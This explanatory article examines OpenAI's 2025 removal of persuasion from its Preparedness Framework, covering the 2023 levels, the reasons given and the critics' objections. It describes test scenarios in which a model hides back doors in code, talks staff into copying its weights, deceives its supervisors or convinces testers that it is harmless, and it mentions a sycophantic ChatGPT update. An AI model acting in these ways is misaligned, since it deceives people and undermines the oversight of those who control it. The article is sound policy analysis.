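# OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its tracked risk categories in 2025

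## The persuasion category OpenAI created in 2023

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its AI models for and what it will do when a model has them. The first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, was published on 18 December 2023 and had four Tracked Categories: cyberattack; help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which means a model's ability to act, gather resources and do AI research without a human directing it. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, has no persuasion category. OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion by other means.

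OpenAI still judges its models by the framework. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, the highest danger level, for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

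### How persuasion got onto the list

In October 2023, before it had a framework for tracking catastrophic risks, OpenAI announced a new Preparedness team under Aleksander Mądry in *Frontier risk and preparedness*. It listed "individualized persuasion" first among the catastrophic risks the team would work on, ahead of cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, though the order may mean nothing. OpenAI also launched a contest for ideas about catastrophic misuse of AI, with $25,000 in credits for each of the best ten entries. Hundreds of people entered, and roughly 70% of them stressed that OpenAI's models could make malicious actors more persuasive, through online radicalization, polarization or political influence. The entries show that people feared this, but they aren't evidence that models could do it. Of the nine winning entries OpenAI named, only one comes near the subject, a proposal about finding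 targets for blackmail and scams. This may be because OpenAI graded partly on uniqueness.

Aleksander Mądry told a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023 that individualized persuasion was one of four "priority catastrophic risk areas" (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023). In a talk dated three days later, he said OpenAI already had one team for people who misuse its products and another for AI systems that themselves turn on people. Preparedness would track changes in what bad actors can do with AI (*Preparedness @ OpenAI*, 2023). So the worry, at least at first, was that propagandists and swindlers would get a much better tool for persuasion.

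Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known statement of this worry in a social media post on 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* page reproduces. He expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The post drew 3.7 million views, and Fox News covered it the following week in Lee's *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (2023). Altman offered no evidence for his forecast in the post. If the forecast is right, however, it is a good reason to measure persuasion separately, because a company watching only for general intelligence would notice the danger too late.

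At a Brookings Institution event in May 2024, Altman said he was more concerned about sophisticated one-to-one persuasion that nobody could carry out before AI than about "more of the same", against which society had built up defences (Brookings, 2024). In October 2025, six months after OpenAI dropped the category, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional AI takeover, according to the notes to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

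OpenAI meant all four Tracked Categories to guard against catastrophic risk, which it defined as any risk that could kill or do "severe harm" to "many individuals", or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Threats to humanity's existence were included. It did not specify how many individuals counted as "many". The company described the four categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine, and it expected to add more as it learned more.

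### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion and manipulation are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses persuasion as the broader term, for any influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons. Manipulation misrepresents things or exploits people's biases, in ways that damage their ability to decide for themselves. Deception, which means planting a false belief, is one kind of manipulation.

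In their example, a fitness coach persuades rationally by showing a client the scientific evidence that exercise is good for health, and manipulates by shaming the client about their body. The client may run the same distance in either case.

One coach can also do both in the same session, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fair persuasion can also lead to a bad result. For example, someone might give a parent good reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counts manipulation as a harm in itself, whether or not the target changes their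 mind, because it tries to get around the target's own reasoning.

OpenAI's 2023 levels are based on how strongly a model's content influences people, regardless of the methods it uses, so an honest op-ed and a dishonest one with the same effect on readers would earn a model the same rating. This lets a tester measure how far readers' opinions moved without having to judge whether the argument was fair. However, a high rating would have indicated only that a model was powerful, not whether it was inclined to mislead.

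### The four levels

OpenAI defined persuasive capability by the level of human persuasive content that a model can "commoditize", or make cheap and plentiful. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human work. OpenAI's examples were a one-to-one conversation with a grassroots campaigner and a highly polished podcast. A model with the campaigner's skill could talk to everyone who was willing, at almost no cost, and could produce every other kind of content up to its level just as cheaply.

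The danger depends on both the quality of the content and the cost of making it. The levels measure only quality because OpenAI assumed the cost would be close to zero.

| Level | What the model's content can match | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are everywhere and have little effect, so more of them changes almost nothing |
| Medium | Typical human writing or talk, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | The model becomes a real help to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote drives and ordinary scams, much like a huge, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
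| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes |
| Critical | Nothing human: the content could get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | Whoever held such a model could use it to control whole countries, get secrets out of people and meddle in democratic politics |

The step from Medium to High is very large, going from a typical stranger making conversation to someone who can influence a whole country. OpenAI did not explain who that person might be, how many people they persuade, or of what. Its stated reason for the High threshold explains little, since it says only that such a model carries about the same risk as a country-wide change agent.

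The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this complaint in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, within days of publication. He took the phrase to mean people and groups who really do persuade at scale, and called it odd. He asked how many people a model should be able to persuade, of what, and under which conditions, to count as High instead of Medium. He marked the whole persuasion section "incomplete" and guessed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, belonged at Low, "maybe a 1.5".

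Two of Mowshowitz's other objections are about substance rather than wording. The first is that a model that can write a typical op-ed can also rewrite it for each reader, try again when it fails, and continue for weeks, so grading it by the op-ed may understate what it can do. The second is that a model at the Critical level would be dangerous to test, because it might persuade the testers that it was harmless.

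The reasons in the table's last column also fit poorly with OpenAI's definition of catastrophe. For CBRN weapons at the Critical level, OpenAI wrote of millions of deaths, and for cyberattack it wrote of hacked military and industrial systems. For persuasion it wrote of elections, secrets and the control of nation-states. These are serious matters, and they could conceivably lead to mass death or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, since a model that controls a nation-state also controls its army, but OpenAI did not explain how they would.

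### What the tests were for

The persuasion category was broader than the table suggests, because OpenAI also placed its tests for deception and social engineering there. Social engineering means tricking people into handing over access or information, for example with a phishing email that appears to come from their company's IT department.

The Beta framework includes a sample scorecard, with "X%" wherever a result would go, and its list of persuasion tests is the best guide to what OpenAI had in mind. Some tests measure whether the model changes people's views on a political issue more than a human does, either through articles or through a long-running conversation with a digital "friend". Others are about actions, such as giving to charity or installing a browser extension. OpenAI would also have looked at actual use, including what share of users were doing political persuasion and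 whether any election campaign relied on its models.

The remaining tests have little to do with politics:

- whether the model can write a phishing email that gets employees to type their passwords into a fake page
- whether a biology laboratory approves research proposals from the model that are subtly dangerous
- whether OpenAI's own staff run code in which the model has hidden a back door
- whether the model can talk an employee into copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a new location

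These help explain the word "tripwire", because in all four, persuasion is a step toward another disaster, such as a theft, an outbreak, or a developer losing control of its model. Propaganda is only half of what the category covers.

OpenAI described its thresholds from Medium to Critical as "speculative" in every category, including persuasion, and promised to refine them as research came in.

### What a rating did

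OpenAI committed to rating each model twice in every category. For the pre-mitigation rating, testers would look for the worst the model could do without safeguards, using specially written prompts and versions of the model with extra training for the misuse in question. For the post-mitigation rating, they would run the same tests with safeguards in place. The company planned to repeat the tests throughout training, including whenever effective computing power (raw power adjusted for better methods) more than doubled.

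OpenAI would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or below, and would develop it further only if that rating was High or below, though work to make the model safer could continue regardless. A High rating before safeguards also required OpenAI to tighten security to prevent anyone from stealing the model and running it without safeguards. A single category could trigger any of these rules, so a model rated Low for weapons, hacking and autonomy but High for persuasion after safeguards could not be released. In this respect, OpenAI treated swaying an election the same way as helping a student make a biological weapon. OpenAI later rated several of its models Medium for persuasion, the highest level that allowed release.

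The rule left OpenAI a fair amount of room because it applied to the rating after safeguards. These could include training the model to refuse certain requests, removing material from its training data, or letting only trusted customers use it. In the sample scorecard, safeguards reduce a model's persuasiveness from that of typical human writing to that of a low-quality article. OpenAI did not explain how safeguards would do this, and it is harder to picture than the equivalent for weapons. A model can refuse to discuss nerve agents and remain useful for nearly everything else, but it needs the same skill to write a persuasive leaflet as it does to write a good cover letter.

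### Who decided

The Preparedness team ran the tests and reported every month. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appointed from across the company, weighed the evidence and recommended what to do. The leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, made these decisions, and the board of directors could reverse them.

OpenAI illustrated the procedure with an imaginary model that reaches High for persuasion. The team raises the rating in its monthly report and supplies the evidence. The chair of the advisory group accepts the rating, which stops the release and starts security work to protect the model from "foreign disinformation groups" who might want to steal it. The team proposes safeguards, the group agrees to them, the leadership approves the plan and the board does not overturn the decision. The model scores Medium in further tests with its safeguards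 on, an outside auditor confirms this if OpenAI can find a qualified one, and OpenAI releases the model. A High rating therefore meant delay and extra work, and would have blocked a release permanently only if the safeguards failed.

Mowshowitz was pleased that the board could overrule the leadership but noted that nobody else could stop a release. The leadership could even decide without the advisory group, which OpenAI wrote had no power to "filibuster". Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to need the agreement of all four bodies before it did anything risky. He compared OpenAI's arrangement to the Challenger space shuttle launch, which engineers could advise against but not veto.

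Under the 2025 framework, much as before, the advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. It is less clear whether the Preparedness team still exists. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. The spokesperson did not mention a research leader for persuasion.

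## What OpenAI changed in April 2025, and its reasons

OpenAI gave its reasons for dropping persuasion in three short passages totaling fewer than 300 words. In the longest, a paragraph in section 2.3 of the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already forbids using its products to manipulate political views. It said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are and keep investigating misuse such as influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert campaigns to shift public opinion. It added that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. The framework is for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and OpenAI wrote that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion."

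In item 4 of the framework's change log, OpenAI listed three replacements for the persuasion category: the Model Spec, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the same day, lists the same three but uses the word "restricting" for political use, while the change log uses "prohibitions".

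For each Tracked Category, OpenAI measures its models' abilities at every covered release, sets the levels of ability that call for safeguards, and publishes the results. From 15 April 2025, it was no longer committed to doing any of this for persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop checking, before release, whether its models could persuade or manipulate people.

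OpenAI also abolished the Low and Medium levels in every category, saying they had played no part in how it ran its preparedness work. Its recent models had already reached Medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, so those ratings would have disappeared even if persuasion had stayed on the list. By removing the category, OpenAI gave up the High threshold, the point at which it would have had to act.

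### The five criteria

In 2023 OpenAI had no formal test for what belonged on the list. It now has five criteria, and a capability has to create a risk that meets all of them:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that runs from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
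- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome without frontier AI (the most advanced models), using tools of the kind available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

The "net new" criterion is easier to meet than it sounds, because OpenAI considers the scale of the outcome, the person responsible and the price. A government could already hire a thousand propagandists in 2021, but if a model lets one person with a laptop do the same work for a few hundred dollars, that counts as new. The last criterion is also broader than its name suggests, since a slow harm can qualify if nobody can stop or repair it.

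OpenAI wrote in a footnote that Meta's recent framework had partly informed the criteria. Version 1.1 of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published ten weeks earlier, required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable (Meta, 2025). OpenAI borrowed heavily from these four criteria and kept Meta's wording for the last two almost intact. Meta had defined "catastrophic" only as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. OpenAI replaced it with "severe" and defined that term with numbers. OpenAI also made measurability a separate criterion. Meta had included a similar requirement under "plausible", which called for a threat scenario that somebody could simulate.

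Meta said it wanted such a filter so that it could concentrate on the most urgent outcomes rather than on theoretical risks that its technology might never present. It also wanted rules that staff could apply and decisions based on evidence. These aims are sensible, but they favour dangers that are easy to specify. A poisoning or a break-in is easier to specify than the gradual corruption of a country's politics because it has a clear beginning and end.

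### Where the old category's parts went

Removing the persuasion category left deception and social engineering without a category. OpenAI loosely included them in its new Research Categories, which cover capabilities that fail the criteria for tracking but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". For each capability, OpenAI promised to work out how the harm might happen, develop better tests, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes to the framework.

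Deception now appears under Undermining Safeguards, alongside colluding with supervising models and planting weaknesses in safety code. Its scope is much narrower than in the Beta framework, because it covers only deception of whoever is supposed to keep the model under control. It would include the 2023 test in which a model inserts a back door into code for OpenAI's own staff, but not a model that deceives a customer or a voter.

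OpenAI still mentions social engineering, but only in a parenthesis in its definition of Long-range Autonomy. It defines this category as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, including tricking people "when needed". The category therefore covers a model that writes a phishing email on its own initiative during an attack, but not one that writes the same email at a criminal's request, because a human is then directing the work. OpenAI's cybersecurity category might cover the criminal's request, but its thresholds are about finding software flaws and automating attacks, and they mention neither phishing nor scams.

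Both research topics matter mainly when combined with another danger. If a model reaches High in a Tracked Category, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would hold against a model that deceives its supervisors or acts alone for long periods. So OpenAI still worries about a model persuading people when this would help the model hack or escape control.

The rest of the old category is on neither list. OpenAI no longer commits to testing whether a model's articles shift political opinion more than human-written ones, whether long conversations with a digital "friend" change people's views on a political issue, or whether a model can get strangers to hand over money. It said it would keep studying persuasion, including its effects on users' emotional well-being, but it did not make the promises about testing and publication that come with a Research Category.

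### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI never laid its reasoning out step by step, but the passages add up to an argument:

1. The Preparedness Framework should cover only capabilities that create a risk of severe harm and meet all five criteria.
2. Persuasion does not meet them.
3. Persuasion still carries risks, and OpenAI can handle its own share of them with rules for its models, rules for its customers and investigations of misuse.
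4. Much of the remainder is beyond any single company and needs lawmakers and shared technical standards.
5. Therefore OpenAI should deal with persuasion outside the framework.

OpenAI explained in a footnote that it set a high bar for the framework so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. This is a defensible choice about what the document is for. Removing persuasion from the framework therefore does not mean OpenAI declared it harmless.

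OpenAI's case for removing persuasion rests almost entirely on the claim that it fails the criteria, but OpenAI offered no support for this claim and did not say which criterion persuasion fails, although it gave reasons for its other changes on the same page. It separated self-improvement from the old autonomy category because it saw a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk there. It demoted nuclear and radiological weapons because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. Under the Beta framework, any team that wanted a change had to summarise the evidence for and against it for the Safety Advisory Group. Presumably somebody did this for persuasion, but the 2025 framework contains no such summary.

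Some of the criteria seem unlikely to explain the removal. Persuasion should pass "net new", since OpenAI had defined the whole category in 2023 by the prospect of persuasive content at almost no cost. It less clearly passes "measurable", but OpenAI had been testing its models for persuasion and publishing ratings, so it would have been awkward to announce that the ratings meant nothing. Persuasion more plausibly fails "instantaneous or irremediable", because opinions usually take time to change and other people can respond in the meantime. But an election result takes effect on a fixed date and is very hard to undo.

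OpenAI's wording suggests that it excluded persuasion on grounds of severity. The sentence that excludes persuasion refers to the definition of severe harm, with its figures in a footnote, and names no other criterion. The Research Categories support this reading, because they exist for dangers that OpenAI can't yet measure or hasn't thought through. OpenAI put nuclear weapons there for that reason, and if the problem with persuasion had been measurement, it could have put persuasion there too. OpenAI must have thought either that persuasion could not even contribute to severe harm, or that other teams should study it. The first is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own text, which lists social engineering among the things an autonomous model might need to carry out a severe attack. The second is more believable, though OpenAI didn't say it.

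OpenAI may also be treating persuasion and AI self-improvement inconsistently. It tracks self-improvement because a sudden acceleration in AI research could have severe consequences that are hard to predict, and could outrun the company's ability to oversee its models. That path to harm is indirect and rather speculative, but OpenAI accepted it. A model that could sway a whole country would also do its worst damage indirectly, through what the country then did. OpenAI may have good grounds for treating the two differently, such as the speed of an AI takeoff, but it would have to explain them.

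Persuasion does need remedies from society, but that is a weak reason to stop tracking it, because plagues and cyberattacks need public remedies too. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to contribute to better pandemic preparedness and better cyberdefence policies in the same table that sets the thresholds for those dangers. It evidently sees no conflict between asking society for help and testing its own models.

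The remedies OpenAI named are also narrow. It pointed to its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops technical standards for recording where media came from, and to its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California. Labeling media this way helps against faked videos but does little about a chatbot that argues well, because its users already know they are talking to a machine.

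### How far the definition of harm moved

OpenAI hardly raised its severity threshold between 2023 and 2025, although one would expect it to have done so if persuasion failed on severity. The sum of money is the same as in the 2023 Beta framework, but the 2025 version changes "many individuals" to thousands of people and "severe harm" to grave injury. OpenAI also dropped a remark that the definition included threats to humanity's existence, but any such threat would easily meet the new threshold.

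So a risk that is too small for the 2025 framework was probably too small for the 2023 one, unless "many" meant only a few hundred in 2023. OpenAI may have decided that it should never have listed persuasion, or changed its mind about what persuasive models can do. Or it may have changed its criteria for listing a capability, which seems to explain the most. In 2023 OpenAI wanted tripwires, and it could list a capability for being a step toward a catastrophe. Persuasion fits that criterion much better than the 2025 criteria, which require the risk a capability creates to be severe, measurable, new, and either sudden or irreparable.

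Both definitions measure harm in lives and money, which makes political damage harder to count, since a stolen election has no obvious death toll or price. Not all governments use only these measures, as examples in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) show. The Forum is an industry body to which OpenAI belongs. The American emergency agency FEMA includes severe disruption to "national morale, and/or government functions" in its definition of a catastrophic incident, so a propaganda campaign that paralysed a government might qualify. The British government sets its threshold for a catastrophe at tens of billions of pounds or more than 1,000 deaths. OpenAI's threshold for deaths is close to the British one, but its financial threshold is several times higher. This matters for fraud, which can cause large financial losses without killing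 anyone.

### The best case for the move

A stronger defence than the one OpenAI wrote would be that monitoring is the right safeguard because of how persuasion does harm. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous as soon as it reaches one person able and willing to use it. Propaganda, however good, has to reach a large audience to have an effect, and that takes accounts, money and a channel that people trust. A test before release can measure the model's skill at persuasion but not whether its users have these things. Investigators who watch how customers use the model can see the campaign itself, and because a campaign takes weeks, they have some chance of stopping it.

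Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) divides risks in a similar way. The framework covers dangerous capabilities, while Microsoft's wider governance programme handles risks that depend heavily on how people use a system and on laws and norms that differ between regions. Microsoft doesn't name persuasion as one of these risks, but it fits the description well. Nearly every government wants to keep nerve agents away from terrorists, but what one country considers manipulation, another may consider ordinary campaigning. The Frontier Model Forum likewise thinks the methods in these frameworks are especially well suited to dangers that most jurisdictions recognise, and notes that culture might shape how people see other AI risks.

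The defence is weaker for chatbots that many people use every day, because the company behind them has already solved the propagandist's distribution problem. One-to-one persuasion, which Altman had said worried him more than ordinary propaganda, needs no channel beyond the chatbot itself.

Persuasion also has good uses. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories they believed. Biology has good uses too, but OpenAI can pick out a fairly small set of dangerous topics within it and train a model to refuse them. It is hard to see an equivalent for persuasion, since the same skill could be used to talk people out of a conspiracy theory or into one. OpenAI could learn from a high score that a model was influential, but not what to do about it.

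Another reason was the need to focus attention. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it was close to building systems that could create a real risk of severe harm, and that the safeguards would need planning across the whole company. It was also releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could be run just as often. Tests like those in the 2023 scorecard, which depend on human readers changing their minds, are poorly suited to that schedule. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, defended the new focus to Axios, saying that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". Later events support her on the priorities at least, since an OpenAI model reached Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026. OpenAI gave no figure for how much effort the persuasion tests had been taking from the others.

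Agarwal was speaking for her employer, but *Fortune* also spoke to an outside defender, an AI safety researcher who stayed anonymous because he had no permission from his own employer to speak publicly. He told Goldman and Kahn that it seemed reasonable to handle disinformation and other malicious persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service. He considered the risk hard to evaluate before release, and more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk that a model will help with a chemical attack or a hack. His reasons are better than OpenAI's, and they concern how well anyone can define and test for the danger, while OpenAI's concern how large it is.

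Several experts welcomed the update's clearer categories and its attention to models that replicate themselves or evade safeguards, but they did not defend the removal of persuasion. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, took no side. He thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its rules on how people use its models, and noted that the persuasive power of AI in politics was still contested.

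### What rival companies tracked

OpenAI wrote that other companies' frameworks had influenced its thinking, and most of those frameworks did not track persuasion either. The table is based on *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in which the research organisation METR compared all twelve of the frontier safety policies it counted in March 2025. OpenAI's entry describes the Beta framework then in force.

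| Company | Dangers its policy covered in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyberattack; CBRN weapons; persuasion; model autonomy |
| Nvidia | Cyberattack; CBRN weapons; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons; automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; automated AI research; models that deliberately undermine human control |
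| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; automated AI research |
| Meta | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI (draft) | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| Magic | Cyberattack; automated AI research; self-replication; biological weapons |
| G42 | Biological weapons; cyberattack |
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons |
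| Cohere | Malware and child sexual exploitation; discriminatory outputs and insecure code |

Only OpenAI and Nvidia listed persuasion, so OpenAI's removal of it left Nvidia as the only company listing it. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described an emerging consensus on CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour, which did not include persuasion. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has since added loss of control to the company's list, but not persuasion.

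This supports OpenAI, but less strongly than a count of ten to two suggests. The companies did not draw up their lists independently. Six of them, including OpenAI, belong to the Forum, and they borrow from one another's documents, as OpenAI did from Meta's. The companies that left persuasion out also may not have thought the danger was too small to include. In a footnote, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) acknowledges the potential risks of highly persuasive models but leaves them out because the capability "is not yet sufficiently understood". Anthropic was consulting experts about it at the time. In OpenAI's scheme, that lack of understanding is a reason to make persuasion a Research Category. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, names advanced manipulation as a possible future addition, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) leaves room for further risk domains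 without specifying them.

Meta's case is the most interesting because OpenAI took its criteria from Meta. The cyber outcomes that Meta wanted to prevent, as METR reproduces them, include widespread economic damage from long-running fraud. In Meta's scenario, a model runs "pig butchering" scams from start to finish for much less than criminals charge for the service. In these scams, a swindler befriends a victim, often over weeks or months, and then takes their savings. The work is almost entirely persuasion. Meta had therefore found a form of persuasion that met its four criteria, and classified it under cybersecurity. OpenAI had named scams among the dangers of a persuasive model in 2023, but in 2025 it did not include them under any heading.

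## The case that the change loosened OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI still studies persuasion and investigates people who use its models for propaganda. Its critics object that it no longer has to take any specific steps before selling a highly persuasive model. The table compares OpenAI's promises on persuasion under each version of the framework with its current promises on the three categories it still tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement.

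| Duty | Persuasion, Beta framework | Persuasion, 2025 framework | Tracked Categories, 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes, with and without safeguards | None | Yes, for every covered release |
| Published rating | A regularly updated scorecard, with no explicit promise to make it public | None | Yes, test results and the reasons for release |
| Bar on release at High | No release until safeguards bring the rating down to Medium | None | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
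| Halt to development at Critical | Only safety work continues until safeguards bring the rating down to High | None | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Monitoring after release | Yes, and the findings feed into the rating | Yes, but with no link to decisions about release | Yes, as one of the safeguards OpenAI can rely on |

The Beta column lists only written promises. OpenAI published persuasion ratings with its models, but its 2023 text guaranteed access to the reports only for the board and people inside the company. It did not explicitly commit to publication until 2025, in the same document that removed persuasion. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post by a critic who considers the company very untrustworthy on safety, OpenAI also broke its Beta promises to have independent auditors check its results and to test versions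 of its models with extra training for the misuse in question.

### A "country-wide change agent" under each version

Suppose OpenAI trains a model that can sway voters as well as a "country-wide change agent", the level it rated High risk for persuasion in 2023, but that is unremarkable at biology, hacking and AI research.

Under the Beta framework, OpenAI tests how persuasive a model is. If the model scores High, OpenAI must add safeguards and test it again, and can release it only if the score falls to Medium.

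The 2025 framework does not require persuasion tests, so OpenAI may never learn how persuasive a model is. If OpenAI runs its automated tests for the three Tracked Categories and finds no High capability, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend that it take no further action. OpenAI can then sell the model and rely on its Model Spec, usage policies and investigators to prevent abuse.

A researcher at OpenAI might still notice a model's talent for persuasion before release, but OpenAI has no rule for what should happen next. Such a finding might have little effect on the launch. *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much, explains that the company had used its evaluations of misbehaviour such as deception more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

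The gap in security has probably narrowed since 2025, but the gap in testing for persuasion remains. The current framework requires strong protection against theft for any model that reaches High in any Tracked Category, and OpenAI's Astra has already gone beyond High for cybersecurity. A model that could sway a country would probably be good at hacking too, so OpenAI would have to protect it from theft anyway.

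### What keeping the category would have achieved

The Beta rule applied only to a model's rating after safeguards, so removing persuasion did not end a flat ban on highly persuasive models. In 2025 OpenAI also rewrote the rule for High in every category, so that it can release a model with High capability if the safeguards are good enough. This weaker-sounding rule would have applied to persuasion too if it had stayed on the list.

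In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz calls the new rule "a rather large retreat on the commitments" but says a few lines later that it is not a functional change, because both versions answer a High risk with safeguards. Both claims can be true because the Beta framework didn't explain how OpenAI would get a model back down to Medium, so readers could hope that it would have to remove the dangerous ability itself. OpenAI ended that hope in the 2025 change log, where it wrote that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

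The new rule is better in one respect. The Beta method was to run the same tests again on the safeguarded model, an approach OpenAI now calls flawed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that safeguards usually work when a tester simply asks for something forbidden, but that a determined user can get around them. A model that refused to write election propaganda might have scored Low for persuasion, even if it would write the same propaganda for anyone who called it a marketing exercise. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI is to assess each safeguard directly, for example by having experts try to break it.

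If OpenAI had kept persuasion as a Tracked Category in 2025, it could still have released a model as persuasive as the change agent. The framework accepts "usage monitoring" as a possible safeguard, so OpenAI could have argued that its monitors would catch propagandists before they did an unacceptable amount of harm. That is close to what OpenAI says it does about influence operations today. With persuasion still tracked, though, OpenAI would have had to write the argument down in a Safeguards Report, submit it to the Safety Advisory Group and publish some information about the safeguards. The change therefore removed a requirement to justify the release more than it removed a ban. That requirement matters because outsiders have no other way to tell whether OpenAI's monitoring is good enough for a particular model.

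### Measuring a danger before it arrives

Mowshowitz had liked the Beta framework for including persuasion when rival companies left it out, and he objects to dropping persuasion more than to any other change to the list. He grants that society and other teams at OpenAI should deal with persuasion at the Medium level. But at Critical, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, and he argues that no response by society could cope with that, even with advance warning. He doesn't think OpenAI should "pass the buck" at High either. A public information campaign against such a model would also have to persuade people, and the model would be much better at it.

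OpenAI's best reply is that nobody has built such a model or shown that one is possible. It promises to review the framework at least once a year, so it can restore persuasion if the evidence changes. Mowshowitz answers that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems, and that waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

His argument is the stronger one. A yearly review is useful only if someone keeps measuring persuasion in a way that makes successive models comparable. OpenAI's continuing research may do this, but the company has not said what result would lead it to restore the category.

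Mowshowitz also thinks persuasion can make its own harms permanent. In his view, the only technical ground for excluding it is the criterion that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He finds that criterion sensible, because people can often cope with a harm that they can fix later. But they have to want to fix it, and a persuasive enough model could talk them out of doing so or convince them, and perhaps other AI systems, that the model was never dangerous. He expects this problem to start well below Critical. OpenAI could reply that people hear from many sources, including rival models, and that one persuasive source rarely outweighs the rest. That reply is reasonable for a model at Medium but weak for one at Critical, given how that level is defined.

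Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. She spoke conditionally and did not single out persuasion, but persuasion fits the pattern because OpenAI's models had reached Medium and the next level would have had consequences.

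OpenAI can answer that it did not treat other risks this way. It released its o1 model with a Medium rating for both persuasion and biological and chemical weapons (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*). It kept the weapons category, and Mowshowitz thinks it strengthened the thresholds. A company that only wanted to escape its own limits would have had as much reason to drop the weapons category. A cynic might respond that limiting persuasion would lose OpenAI more money, since a less persuasive model is worse at much of the work people pay for. There is no direct evidence that this influenced OpenAI.

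Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI who founded a group that fights manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that "downgrading deception" looked like a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. "Deception" is slightly inaccurate, since OpenAI kept part of that subject under Undermining Safeguards, but the reason he gave was about persuasion.

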